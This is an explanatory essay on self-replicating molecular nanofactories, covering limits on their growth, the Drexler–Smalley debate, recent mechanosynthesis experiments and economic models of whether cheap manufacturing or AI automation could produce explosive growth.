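Freitas and Merkle use the term "Fallacy of the Substrate" for describing a replicator without saying what raw materials it uses. Drexler's assembler floats in a bottle of ready-made chemicals, and its doubling time of 1,000 seconds holds only until they run out. Phoenix thought feedstock would be the main uncertainty in the cost of a nanofactory, since very pure, complex chemicals can cost thousands of dollars a gram. At $1,000 a gram, the material for one 9.4 kg factory would cost over $9 million.

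If the factories can't make an ingredient themselves, they can eventually grow only as fast as its supply. If nanofactories doubled twice a day but the chemical industry that feeds them doubled every ten years, the number of working factories would soon be doubling every ten years too. Factories could avoid this by making their own feedstock from air, water or common minerals, but each copy would then need more machinery, energy and time. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, estimated about 100 megajoules per kilogram for machines that take their material from living things, which is only a fifth of Phoenix's figure but would still add up to a great deal of heat.

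### Room to grow

Geometry also limits machines that spread outwards. Sandberg notes that the volume anyone can reach in time t is at most 4πc³t³/3, where c is the speed of light. Exponential growth eventually overtakes this cubic growth. After a century of expansion at the speed of light, the next doubling of the volume takes 26 years, and after a thousand years it takes 260.

The bound would apply early at Drexler's pace. To keep up that pace, the machines would have to outweigh the Sun after about 43 hours. By then, light from the starting point would have covered only about a thousandth of the distance to the nearest star, so the machines would already have run out of material. On the Earth's surface, growth would slow much earlier, because a spreading population adds new members mostly at its edge, while those in the middle have used up what was near them.

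### The supply of designs

Hall considered the supply of designs the most important constraint. In his eight-day series, engineers have to finish all the designs at practically the same time, so building the machines takes trivial time compared with designing them. Engineers could prepare, say, ten designs in advance and use them all in about a week. After that burst of acceleration, the factories would keep copying the last design, and growth would be exponential, with a fixed doubling time.

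Testing makes the problem worse, because nobody can try out the tenth design on real equipment until the ninth machine exists. Phoenix's 40-day estimate likewise assumed that nothing would need redesigning. If every design needs at least a time d for testing and repair, n designs take at least n·d. That total grows without limit as n grows, so the sum of the shrinking generations is no longer finite. If d is one month, 25 designs take more than two years instead of eight days.

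A singularity of Hall's kind therefore requires design work to speed up along with the factories, so that d shrinks from one generation to the next. Good and Vinge expected better minds to provide that speedup, but Hall's equations have no term for intelligence because they treat the designs as given. This is where the design limit applies to replication. Faster computers from the same factories could shorten simulations and some of the testing, but each generation would still need a new machine that works, and the rest of d would depend on how much of the engineering could be automated.

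### Bacteria

Bacteria are working self-replicating machines, and they have had billions of years to grow. The table lists them alongside the proposed machines, with the time each would take to grow from a single copy to a tonne if resources were unlimited.

| Replicator | Mass of one copy | Time to copy itself | From one copy to a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's assembler (1986) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg | 17 minutes | 18 hours |
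| Hall's simple robot arm | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ kg | 28 hours | 83 days |
| Phoenix's nanofactory | 9.4 kg | 9 to 12 hours | 3 days |
| *E. coli* in the laboratory | about 10⁻¹⁵ kg | 20 minutes | 20 hours |
| *E. coli* in the wild | about 10⁻¹⁵ kg | about 15 hours | 37 days |

In rich conditions, the gut bacterium *E. coli* reproduces almost as fast as Drexler's assembler, and in theory its descendants would outweigh the Earth in under two days. Its growth rate depends heavily on its food. In *Evidence for a bimodal distribution of Escherichia coli doubling times*, Irwin, Nguyen and colleagues (2010) measured doubling times of 17 to 18 minutes in a rich broth. The same strain took 51 to 54 minutes in a defined medium (a mixture of known chemicals), where the cells have to make more of their own components.

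Bacteria grow much more slowly outside the laboratory, though this is hard to observe directly. In *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild*, Gibson, Wilson and colleagues (2018) estimated the number of generations per year by dividing the rate at which a species accumulates mutations per year in nature by its mutation rate per generation in the laboratory. They estimated that *E. coli* divides about once every 15 hours, 45 times slower than its laboratory best, and the cholera bacterium about once every 1.1 hours. Across bacteria, they estimated a median doubling time of about 7 hours, with most species between 1 and 100 hours. The method assumes that mutation rates per generation are the same in both settings, which is doubtful because stress tends to raise them. Correcting for this would make the estimated doubling times in the wild longer.

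But slow division doesn't fully explain why bacteria haven't buried the planet. Even at one division every 15 hours, the descendants of one *E. coli* cell would outweigh the Earth in less than three months if all of them lived. Over the long run, cells must die or get washed away about as fast as others divide. Food runs out, waste builds up, and viruses and single-celled predators kill many of them. The standard description of a population in a limited space adds one term to exponential growth:

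dN/dt = (ln 2/T) · N · (1 − N/K)

Here K is the largest population that the surroundings can support. While N is small, the population doubles every T. As N approaches K, growth falls towards zero, however short T is. In a flask, K depends mainly on the nutrients, while in a gut or a pond it also depends on everything else living there.

Nanofactories would have no predators, and their owners would bring the feedstock to them. The carrying capacity K would then depend on how much feedstock and power people supplied and how many factories they had a use for. It could be very large, and it could rise as the factories built power plants and mines. Bacteria are therefore a better guide to free-floating assemblers than to enclosed factories.

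Bacteria also get much of their speed from other organisms. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, the computer scientist Szabo points out that no bacterium is self-sufficient, because each relies on a surrounding food web. He suggests that the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows very slowly, and that replicators able to live on simple materials probably have to copy themselves more slowly. If the same trade-off applies to machines, a factory that could start from air and rock would take much longer to copy itself than Drexler's assembler in its bottle of chemicals. Szabo also doubts that diamond-like machinery allows enough different designs for self-copying to work at all. There may be no arrangement of, say, 10 million carbon atoms that can build a copy of itself.

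## Whether molecular manufacturing can be built, and how far it has come

The growth figures for nanofactories are all based on a machine that can place molecules quickly and almost without error. Nobody has built one, and scientists have argued for decades about whether anyone can. They had few relevant experiments until 2025 and 2026, when a Canadian company published a series of direct tests of the central idea.

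### The case in *Nanosystems*

That idea is mechanosynthesis, which means forming chosen chemical bonds by mechanically moving reactive molecules into position. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they collide the right way round. Chemists choose the ingredients and conditions, but they usually can't choose which of many identical sites on a surface will react. In mechanosynthesis, a machine holds a reactive molecule by a handle, presses it against the chosen site until a bond forms, and pulls back. If the new bond is stronger than the bond to the handle, the molecule stays behind.

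Drexler set out the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists the book's targets, including devices that each perform more than a million operations per second, a one-kilogram product made in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), and factories that double their own capacity in the same time.

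The speed comes from small size. An arm a millionth as long as a factory robot's, moving at the same speed, has a millionth as far to travel, so it can make a million times as many strokes per second. The reliability comes from stiffness. Heat makes every part of a machine jitter, and the typical size of the jitter is

σ = √(k_B·T/κ)

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and κ is the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre jitters by about 0.02 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Neighbouring atoms on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart, so the arm would have to stray six times its typical jitter to end up nearer the wrong atom. The chance of that is about one in a billion. An arm a tenth as stiff would miss about one time in twenty, which explains why Drexler wanted to build with diamond-like materials.

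Drexler also argued that holding two molecules in the right position speeds up their reaction. They vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second, so they get about a million chances to react in a millionth of a second. This assumes that the most likely reaction is the one the designer wants, which Drexler's best-known critic disputed.

### The exchange with Smalley

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, argued against molecular manufacturing in a 2001 *Scientific American* article. He said a machine could control a reaction only by holding every atom involved, with a separate "finger" for each. The fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would not all fit around the reaction (the "fat fingers" problem). They would also bond to the atoms they carried and fail to let go (the "sticky fingers" problem).

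*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the letters that followed. Drexler replied that none of his proposals used such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbours. He added that enzymes and ribosomes (the machines in cells that build proteins) do precise chemistry without fingers, so fingers aren't necessary.

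Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he thought this left Drexler with a dilemma. Enzymes need water, and chemistry in water can't produce a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminium, so a machine that used enzymes could make little beyond what living things make. Working without water would require a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Smalley also asked how the machine would get its enzymes, detect damaged ones and correct mistakes.

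Smalley overstated the need for water, since some enzymes work in organic solvents, but Drexler's reply didn't depend on that. He wrote that nanofactories would contain no enzymes, and that conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together. Chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site would take the place of the solvents and catalysts used in a flask. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would change the position, the molecules or the neighbouring groups, or choose something else to make. He considered damage and errors ordinary engineering problems, which factories handle with spare parts and computer control.

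In the last letter, Smalley compared this to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He wrote that pushing molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the intended one, because the outcome depends on the movements of many atoms and the arm controls only a few. He expected the list of reactions that work reliably to be "very, very short".

By then the open question was no longer about fingers but about how many useful reactions a mechanical tool can carry out reliably, which couldn't be settled by letter. None of the experts Open Philanthropy later interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled whether molecular manufacturing is possible.

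### Jones's case for soft machines

The physicist Richard Jones, then at the University of Sheffield, objected to the machinery more than to the chemistry. His main argument, published in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008, answered enthusiasts who reason that if evolution can build working molecular machines out of soft proteins, engineers should do far better with diamond. Jones argued that proteins suit the conditions inside a cell and diamond machinery might not. At that scale water behaves like molasses, moving molecules constantly batter every part, and surfaces that come close together stick. Living machines depend on these effects. Random motion shakes a protein chain until it folds into shape, and attraction between its parts holds it there. A rigid machine has to resist the same forces, and its large surface area relative to its volume also makes friction a serious problem.

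In his book *Soft Machines*, Jones wrote that he did not think rigid nanomachines contradicted any physical law, only that their supporters underestimated the difficulties. He thought they would have almost no economic importance if they worked only in a vacuum at low temperature. The statement on the magazine's contents page that tiny repair robots "violate the laws of physics" was not his claim.

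In the comments on *Coming soon (or not)*, a post on Jones's blog Soft Machines, one defender of molecular manufacturing replied that a factory could keep its machinery in a vacuum and build tougher devices for use outside. The defender argued that such factories might pay for themselves even if they needed liquid helium, provided they made solar cells and chemical plants with almost no labour. Jones answered that industrial processes that need either very high vacuum or liquid helium are painfully expensive, and that he couldn't immediately think of one that needs both. Cooling with liquid nitrogen is cheaper, but he pointed out that it only halves the thermal jitter.

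Halving the jitter cuts errors by much more than half. By the formula above, an arm with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre would miss its atom one time in twenty at room temperature but only about one time in 8,000 at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Jones's objection is therefore strongest against machines that have to work in water or in the body, including free-floating assemblers. For an enclosed nanofactory, it is mostly an objection about cost.

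### What the reviewers concluded

The US Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, whether molecular self-assembly could work as a manufacturing method. In self-assembly, molecules in a fluid form a structure without anyone placing them. The council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) concluded that the method works for materials and simple devices but fails for complicated products, because simple self-assembly cannot correct errors and a serious error becomes more likely as the number of parts rises.

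The committee also considered Drexler's proposal, which it found hard to evaluate because his calculations used accepted science but there were few experiments to check them against. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or energy efficiency that such systems might reach, and that calculating that a structure would be stable doesn't show how to build it. It compared the work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket, published 54 years before the first satellite was launched. It recommended funding researchers who could test the theory with experiments.

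Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, briefly investigated the subject in 2015 and found no scientific consensus. Its interviewees generally thought some form of the technology was possible in principle. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who works with scanning microscopes, thought it would work only for a limited range of materials. Jones doubted that soft machines could ever be used to build hard ones, though he couldn't rule it out. Drexler had come to favour starting with soft, biological materials, as did Jones, while Moriarty preferred building directly with microscopes.

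### Building with microscopes

A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a fine tip just above a surface, close enough for a small electric current to cross the gap. The current depends so strongly on distance that the microscope can map single atoms, and the tip can also move them. In 1990 IBM researchers reported spelling the company's name in xenon atoms. The National Research Council noted that most early work of this kind moved weakly held atoms across smooth metal at very low temperatures. Strong bonds are harder to control, partly because researchers rarely know which atoms are at the end of the tip.

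CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that wants to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing, has found a way round this. Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who spent years on the theory, have co-authored some of its work. For a long time outsiders heard little about that work because the company filed patents instead of submitting journal articles, according to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by one of its researchers.

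Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) described the method in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. They replaced the microscope's sharp tip with a broad, flat silicon crystal and scattered tall molecules on the surface below it. Each molecule stands on three legs and has a head of two carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. As the crystal passes over, each molecule acts as a probe that images the crystal's face, so the researchers can see the atoms they are working on.

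The same molecules serve as the tools. A higher voltage knocks off the iodine cap and exposes a highly reactive carbon atom. The researchers line up this atom with one hydrogen atom on the crystal, turn the voltage to zero and bring the two together, 0.05 nanometres closer at each attempt. Closing the gap removes the energy barrier to the reaction, so the hydrogen atom moves to the molecule even in extreme cold, as it did in 27 of 28 trials.

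In May 2026 the company's researchers added atoms as well as removing them. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments, which were done at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero. The researchers stripped two hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface to make a landing site, then pressed a tool against it and pulled back, leaving the tool's two carbon atoms on the silicon. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. They put a second pair beside the first in 71 of 73 attempts, lengthened one pair into a four-atom chain in 45 of 49, and lengthened the other in 27 of 32. If the steps are independent, all four would succeed about 70% of the time. The largest pattern was an X of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms, with each pair attached to the silicon but not to the other pairs.

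In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, moving it straight toward the surface and back. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%), and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. This is much what Smalley predicted in his last argument, since pushing produced a reaction, but it was the intended one only about half the time.

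The researchers then replaced the tool's germanium atom with a carbon atom, which holds the head more firmly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used it to cut an L shape about ten atoms in size, and could also remove a stray atom when one attempt dislodged too many.

These results support Drexler's reply that when a reaction goes wrong, engineers can change the conditions. Putting hydrogen on the silicon and preparing a landing site also raised the success rate for placing carbon, from 54% to 93%. Smalley's doubt about the length of the list of reliable reactions is harder to dismiss. So far the company can reliably remove hydrogen, remove silicon, attach a pair of carbon atoms and join one pair to another. A working machine would need many more reactions, and its tools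 would have to build in three dimensions on top of what they had already built.

Speed has received less attention. The CBN researchers take a new image after each small step closer, so one operation probably takes minutes. A team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States has automated the placement of molecules on a surface, as AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reported in September. According to Techno-Science's *Esta IA constrói um material, molécula por molécula*, the AI-run microscope arranged 37 carbon monoxide molecules in a honeycomb on copper. It needed about 900 operations over more than 25 hours, or one every 100 seconds, and a person sometimes had to repair the tip. The placement was accurate enough that the pattern affected electrons much as graphene does, as planned. But the microscope only pushed molecules sideways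 across the metal, which is far easier than making strong bonds.

### DNA, proteins and the soft route

The soft route starts with molecules that assemble themselves. In DNA origami, researchers mix one long strand of DNA with many short ones that match different parts of it, and the short strands fold the long one into a planned shape. A single test tube can yield billions of copies at once, far more than any microscope can build. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) reports that the field has progressed from fixed shapes to moving devices, sensors and drug carriers. Stability and large-scale manufacture are still obstacles.

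Some DNA devices work like very slow robots. In 2017 researchers at Caltech built one that took about a day to walk across a DNA board, pick up six molecules of two kinds and sort them into separate places. Researchers have also designed new proteins. In 2003 a group at the University of Washington made one with a fold that nobody had seen in any organism, and AI programs now design new proteins routinely. The National Research Council described a natural motor protein that engineers had altered so that they could stop it by adding zinc and restart it by removing the zinc.

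The ribosome is the best evidence that molecular machines can build with atomic precision. A bacterial ribosome adds roughly 20 amino acids a second, about 50,000 times slower than Drexler's target of a million operations a second, and gets perhaps one in several thousand wrong. *E. coli* can still copy itself in 20 minutes, because a fast-growing cell has tens of thousands of ribosomes and its proteins usually tolerate a few mistakes. So a self-copying system can use many slow devices instead of fast ones, provided that each is small compared with what it can produce.

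The difficulty is getting from soft machines to stiff ones. Drexler described to Open Philanthropy a printer made of biological molecules that would work in liquid and move in steps of about a nanometre. Its parts would be too flexible to position small molecules accurately, so it would build with larger blocks. Engineers would then use its products to make stiffer machines. Nobody has done this yet, and it is the step Jones doubts most.

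### The distance to a self-copying factory

*Nanomedicine, Volume I* estimates that a simple two-armed assembler, supplied with power and instructions from outside, would contain about 16 million atoms. Its mass would be roughly 50 times that of a ribosome. If each operation adds two atoms, building one assembler takes eight million operations. That would take about 25 years at Oak Ridge's pace and about eight seconds at the pace in *Nanosystems*.

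Errors matter even more than speed. If each operation fails with probability p, the chance that n operations all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have an even chance of building a flawless assembler in eight million operations, p must be about one in 12 million. Cowie and colleagues failed in 24 of 351 operations, or about one in 15. Even the 163 perfect silicon removals show only that the error rate is probably below 2%.

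| | Shown by late 2026 | Needed for the assembler or nanofactory |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one device | About one move every 100 seconds | Over a million operations per second |
| Errors when adding atoms | 1 in 15 | About 1 in 12 million, without correction |
| Largest pattern of added atoms | 18 carbon atoms | About 16 million atoms |
| Working temperature | 4 kelvin to add carbon, 77 kelvin to remove silicon | About 300 kelvin (room temperature) |
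| Uses of each tool | One | Millions, with reloading |

The comparison is harsher than it has to be, because a factory could build small parts, test them and throw away the bad ones, so an error would spoil one part instead of a whole machine. If each part took a thousand operations, an error rate of one in a thousand would leave more than a third of the parts perfect. The 18-atom record also isn't a physical limit. But better accuracy won't close the gap in the last row of the table. The CBN researchers move to a fresh molecule for each operation, while a factory would have to reload its tools automatically, using machinery it could also build.

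### Forecasts for nanomachinery

In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4* (2009), Hall thought that a large, well-funded effort that tried many routes at once might produce early, limited laboratory prototypes within a decade. He didn't expect anyone to mount such an effort, so his guess was "2030 or even 2040". Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that a version of molecular manufacturing able to change society might take less than ten years, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other experts Open Philanthropy interviewed expected it to take longer.

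The ten years have passed, but the conditions Drexler and Phoenix set were never met. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, relatively little money goes into developing the technology. CBN is the closest thing to a dedicated effort, with partial funding from the Canadian government and nearly 60 authors on one paper. There is now a plan of the kind the National Research Council found missing in 2006. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that set out to design and eventually build a diamond-like nanofactory, says the first known attempt to describe a complete experimental path to one appeared in 2025.

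Whether Hall was right depends on what counts as a prototype. If a molecular tool that makes a chosen bond at a chosen place counts, CBN's researchers got there in 2026, four years ahead of his earlier date. But Hall was writing about nanomachinery, and so far the machine that does the moving on this route is a laboratory microscope, with molecules only at the point of contact. On this record, a molecular arm or gear that does useful work in a dry, rigid system looks unlikely by 2030. It looks less unlikely by 2040, since the company went from removing single hydrogen atoms to joining carbon chains in about five months. A factory that copies itself would come later still, because it needs thousands of such parts to work together.

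## Whether cheap manufacturing would speed up the whole economy

If engineers built a nanofactory that copies itself, its effect on the world would depend on more than its copying speed, because factories are only one part of an economy. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, Hall proposed measuring a singularity by the growth rate of the world economy. He reasoned that clever people and machines matter because they get things done faster and more cheaply, so there is no need to settle whose intelligence has grown. By this definition, a technology that makes nobody cleverer can still cause a singularity if it speeds up growth enough.

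### Hanson's growth modes

Economic growth has sped up enormously at least twice. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) describes this pattern by dividing human history into periods of roughly steady exponential growth, or growth modes.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speedup over the previous mode | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | – | 9 |
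| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

If a third change of this kind sped up growth by 60 to 250 times, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's article gives "from a week to a month", which fits a different estimate he made. In a passage that Treder (2005) quotes in *Next Big Thing*, Hanson estimated that industrial growth was still speeding up towards a doubling time of about six years. Speeding up growth by 60 to 250 times from there gives a doubling time of nine days to five weeks.

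Two past jumps in the growth rate are weak evidence for a third. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson wrote that the history only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. The early figures are also rough. In Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, Holden Karnofsky points out that the same history could be one continuous acceleration rather than a series of separate modes.

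The pattern does show that such changes are rare. World output grew fairly steadily between 1950 and 2003, and Hanson could not trace any short burst of growth to a particular technology, though commercial computers, nuclear power and genetic engineering all arrived in those years. Most great inventions sustain an existing growth mode rather than start a new one.

### Hall's one-year economy

Hall found a jump of 60 times or more hard to believe. If every mode lasts for a similar number of doublings and each is many times faster than the last, the whole series ends in a finite time, like his Zeno's Factory. To avoid this, he assumed that each jump is a quarter the size of the last, going from 250 to 60 to 15. He estimated that the economy would then grow by 70 to 100% a year, doubling about once a year. He expected the shift to take about a decade and to come between the 2020s and the 2040s.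 He called the reasoning a shot in the dark, which is fair, since many other rules would fit the first two jumps equally well.

In the Foresight Institute's *What Foresight is about*, Hall argued that the technologies behind earlier jumps in growth were "autogenous", meaning that they reproduce themselves, as crops and machine tools do, and that nanofactories would be the next example. He wrote that a nanofactory would only have to copy itself in a year and a half to bring growth like that of Moore's Law to the physical economy.

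The arithmetic is slightly off. Something that doubles every 18 months grows by a factor of 2^(12/18) ≈ 1.59 a year, or 59%, and 70% growth would need a copying time of about 16 months. This error hardly matters, because Phoenix's nanofactory would copy itself about a thousand times faster than Hall required. The larger problem is that Hall treats the factories' growth rate as the growth rate of the whole economy.

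Ordinary industry already comes close to passing his test. Hanson writes in Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that factories today can usually double physical capital (machines, buildings and anything else people use to make other things) within a few weeks to a few months. The world economy still takes many years to double, because new machines are of little use without people to work with them.

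### Hanson's conditions for explosive growth

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, worked out what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow explosively. Growth depends on people putting resources into new capital when they could have consumed them, and they do so only if the return is high enough. Hanson used a standard formula for the return they require:

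r = p + a·g

Here r is the yearly return on investment, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, p is the return people want just for waiting (about 3%), and a is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer (about 1). People require a 5% return at 2% growth, but would require 62% at 59% growth, because people who expect to be much richer next year see little point in saving for it.

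The formula applies to the worst investment that anyone still makes. Investors fund the best projects first and continue until the next one is barely worth funding. For the economy to keep growing at 59% a year, even that last project would have to return 62%, so the technology would have to improve almost every kind of investment.

Hanson thought competition would prevent a few spectacular projects from raising the average return. Hardly anyone holds a long-term right to carry out a particular project, so investors race to be first and start as soon as they expect an ordinary return. This race uses up most of the extra profit. Microsoft's control of PC operating systems, for example, gave it many very profitable opportunities, but companies had already spent heavily competing to become the dominant supplier. Hanson concluded that a technology that makes a moderate number of projects far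 more productive may not affect growth at all if people expect it.

Investments also have to benefit people who didn't make them, as when other firms copy a new invention. In Hanson's model, 59% growth requires investing about 49% of the economy's resources in new capital if investors keep half of the total benefit. If they keep all of it, the required investment rises to 97%.

Even a technology with many uses can run into bottlenecks, because most production needs things such as land, energy, specialised workers, transport and legal approval. Hanson argued that making electricity almost free to generate would have little short-term effect on the economy, because most of the price of electricity covers delivery. He thought that no technology so far had met his conditions, though all new technologies together might push the economy into fast growth by about 2150.

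### Goods that cost a hundredth as much

Manufacturing makes up roughly 15% of world output. If nanofactories made all manufactured goods a hundred times cheaper, the effect on total output would depend on how easily people could substitute those goods for other things.

If people kept spending the same share of their income on goods, they would buy a hundred times as many, and total output would rise by a factor of 100^0.15 ≈ 2. If they needed goods and services in fixed proportions, the cost of what they buy would fall from 1 to 0.85 + 0.15/100 = 0.8515, so the same income would buy only 17% more. Making the goods free would raise this to 18%. In rich countries, spending on food and factory goods has fallen as a share of income as they have become cheaper, which suggests the real gain would be closer to 17% than to a doubling.

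Either way, the gain happens only once. Even in the favourable case, output would double every year only if goods became a hundred times cheaper every year.

A nanofactory might also replace more than today's manufacturing, since it could make building materials, solar panels and medical equipment, and perhaps some food. If half of all spending went on things that became a hundred times cheaper, output would rise tenfold in the favourable case, but would not quite double if proportions stayed fixed. A tenfold rise is comparable to the gap between a poor country and a rich one, but growth would slow again afterwards unless something else kept it going.

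Total output is also an imperfect measure of such a change. If goods become a hundred times more plentiful and their price falls to match, the usual statistics record a modest gain, but an army can build a hundred times as many drones. So a world with slow measured growth could still pass the test of irreversible change, through war for instance. These examples do rule out the simpler argument that the economy must double quickly because factories do.

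### More factories, the same number of workers

A second calculation assumes that the factories multiply but the number of workers stays fixed. Suppose that all capital grows by 59% a year, as in Hall's example, and that capital earns a third of income and labour the rest. The most common textbook formula is then Y = K^(1/3) · L^(2/3), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. Output grows by a factor of 1.59^(1/3) ≈ 1.17, or 17%, a year and doubles every four and a half years, more than three times as fast as in Hanson's industrial mode.

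The formula assumes that capital can keep replacing labour at a steady rate. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the textbook formula and 0 when production needs the two in fixed proportions. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. At 0.5, the same growth in capital gives very different results:

| Time | Capital | Output if the elasticity is 1 | Output if the elasticity is 0.5 |
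|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 1.59 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| 3 years | 4 | 1.59 | 1.33 |
| 10 years | 102 | 4.7 | 1.49 |
| Limit | No limit | No limit | 1.5 |

In the last column, multiplying capital by a hundred raises output by half, and adding more would not raise it further. Investors would stop building factories long before that point, because each new one would add almost nothing to output.

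Jones and Tonetti also have historical evidence that bears on nanofactories. They treat production as a set of tasks that all have to be done, so the slowest tasks, or "weak links", hold back the rest. In a later version of the paper, they estimate that if American machines had improved as fast as they did after 1950 but had not taken over any new tasks, 87% of the growth in business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. (The estimate partly depends on ChatGPT's guesses about which tasks machines were doing at different dates, which Jones and Tonetti acknowledge as a weakness.) A nanofactory would be a vastly better machine for making things, but machines already do much of that work. Going by this history, most of its effect on growth would come from the new tasks it took over.

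A reader of Overcoming Bias described an extreme case in which a factory clones itself whenever a person pushes a button. In the end, the reader wrote, the factories could multiply only as fast as the people available to push the buttons. One person could push a great many buttons, so that limit is a long way off. But people would also have to find sites, settle disputes with the neighbours, and decide what to make.

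### Machines that do people's work

For these reasons Hanson looked for something that would affect every part of the economy. In rich countries, about two-thirds of all income pays for labour directly. He argued that much of the rest pays for it indirectly, since profits, for example, largely reflect earlier work by entrepreneurs. Even radical nanotechnology, he wrote in 2008, would only cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was then less than 10% of US output. Machines that could do people's work would lower costs in nearly all investment projects, including the worst ones, and so meet the hardest of his 1998 conditions.

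Hanson pictured jobs as a landscape, with the most human ones on high ground, and machines as a rising sea. So far, automating some jobs has usually made the remaining human jobs more valuable. Mass-produced cars hurt saddle makers, but they raised the pay of machinists and car designers. If machines came close to human ability in general, a small further improvement would let them take over many jobs at once, and factories could then make new machine workers far faster than parents and schools can raise human ones.

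The simplest description of that economy is the AK model, Y = A·K, where Y is output, K is capital and A is the output from each unit of capital. The model has no labour term, so doubling capital doubles output. Hanson thinks this could plausibly let the economy double every month or so. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed several strands of the research and found a robust result that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if machines did no research.

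The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects to models of this kind because growth has to slow down if output grows with K^α, where K is capital, and α is even slightly less than 1, perhaps because nobody can manufacture more land. This is correct, but the slowdown can take a long time. With α at 0.9, the growth rate falls by half only after capital has grown about a thousandfold. With α at 0.95, it takes about a millionfold increase.

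The share of work that machines take over matters more. If production needs all tasks in fixed proportions and people must still do a share f of them, output can grow by at most a factor of 1/f before it needs more people. Automating 15% of the work allows a gain of 18%, the same as free manufactured goods, and automating a third allows 50%. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses the case where people keep one task in 20, which allows a 20-fold increase. He expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by the time the economy has grown that much. Jones and Tonetti are more cautious. In their simulations, automation speeds up growth so gradually that output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would otherwise have been.

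Hanson's conclusion is therefore close to Vinge's. Both think nanotechnology alone would fall short for lack of minds, but they give different reasons. Vinge thought it would stall because people could not design enough for it to make, while Hanson's reason is that manufacturing is a small part of the economy and most of the rest needs people. Treder, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quoted Hanson to support the idea that molecular manufacturing would bring a new industrial revolution, but the quoted passage is about machines that can do almost everything people do.

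Vinge thought a singularity required minds better than human, while Hanson thought machines as capable as people would be enough. Hanson's preferred way to build them was to copy a particular person's brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy works. If he is right, a singularity in the broad sense is possible without superintelligence, but the technology behind it would be a form of AI.

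### The industrial explosion

Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, has calculated how fast such an economy could grow with ordinary factories. He took US government tables of what each of about 400 industries bought from the others in 2017, replaced the employees with robots and computers, and used a method of von Neumann's to find the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (Binder, 2026) puts the doubling time at nine months to 1.2 years if the economy reinvests everything, allowing for construction delays and poorer ores, and at 1.2 to 2.2 years if people consume a plausible share of the output. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, he lets industries switch to methods that use fewer machines and more labour, because labour would be cheap, and the fastest doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

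So an automated economy could roughly meet Hall's 18-month condition with 2017 technology and no nanofactories. Binder assumes that AI can do all the work, and he grants that economists who expect slow growth may be right to doubt this. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. Vasco Grilo, who reposted it, thought the analysis showed that an industrial explosion is possible but gave very little information about how likely it is.

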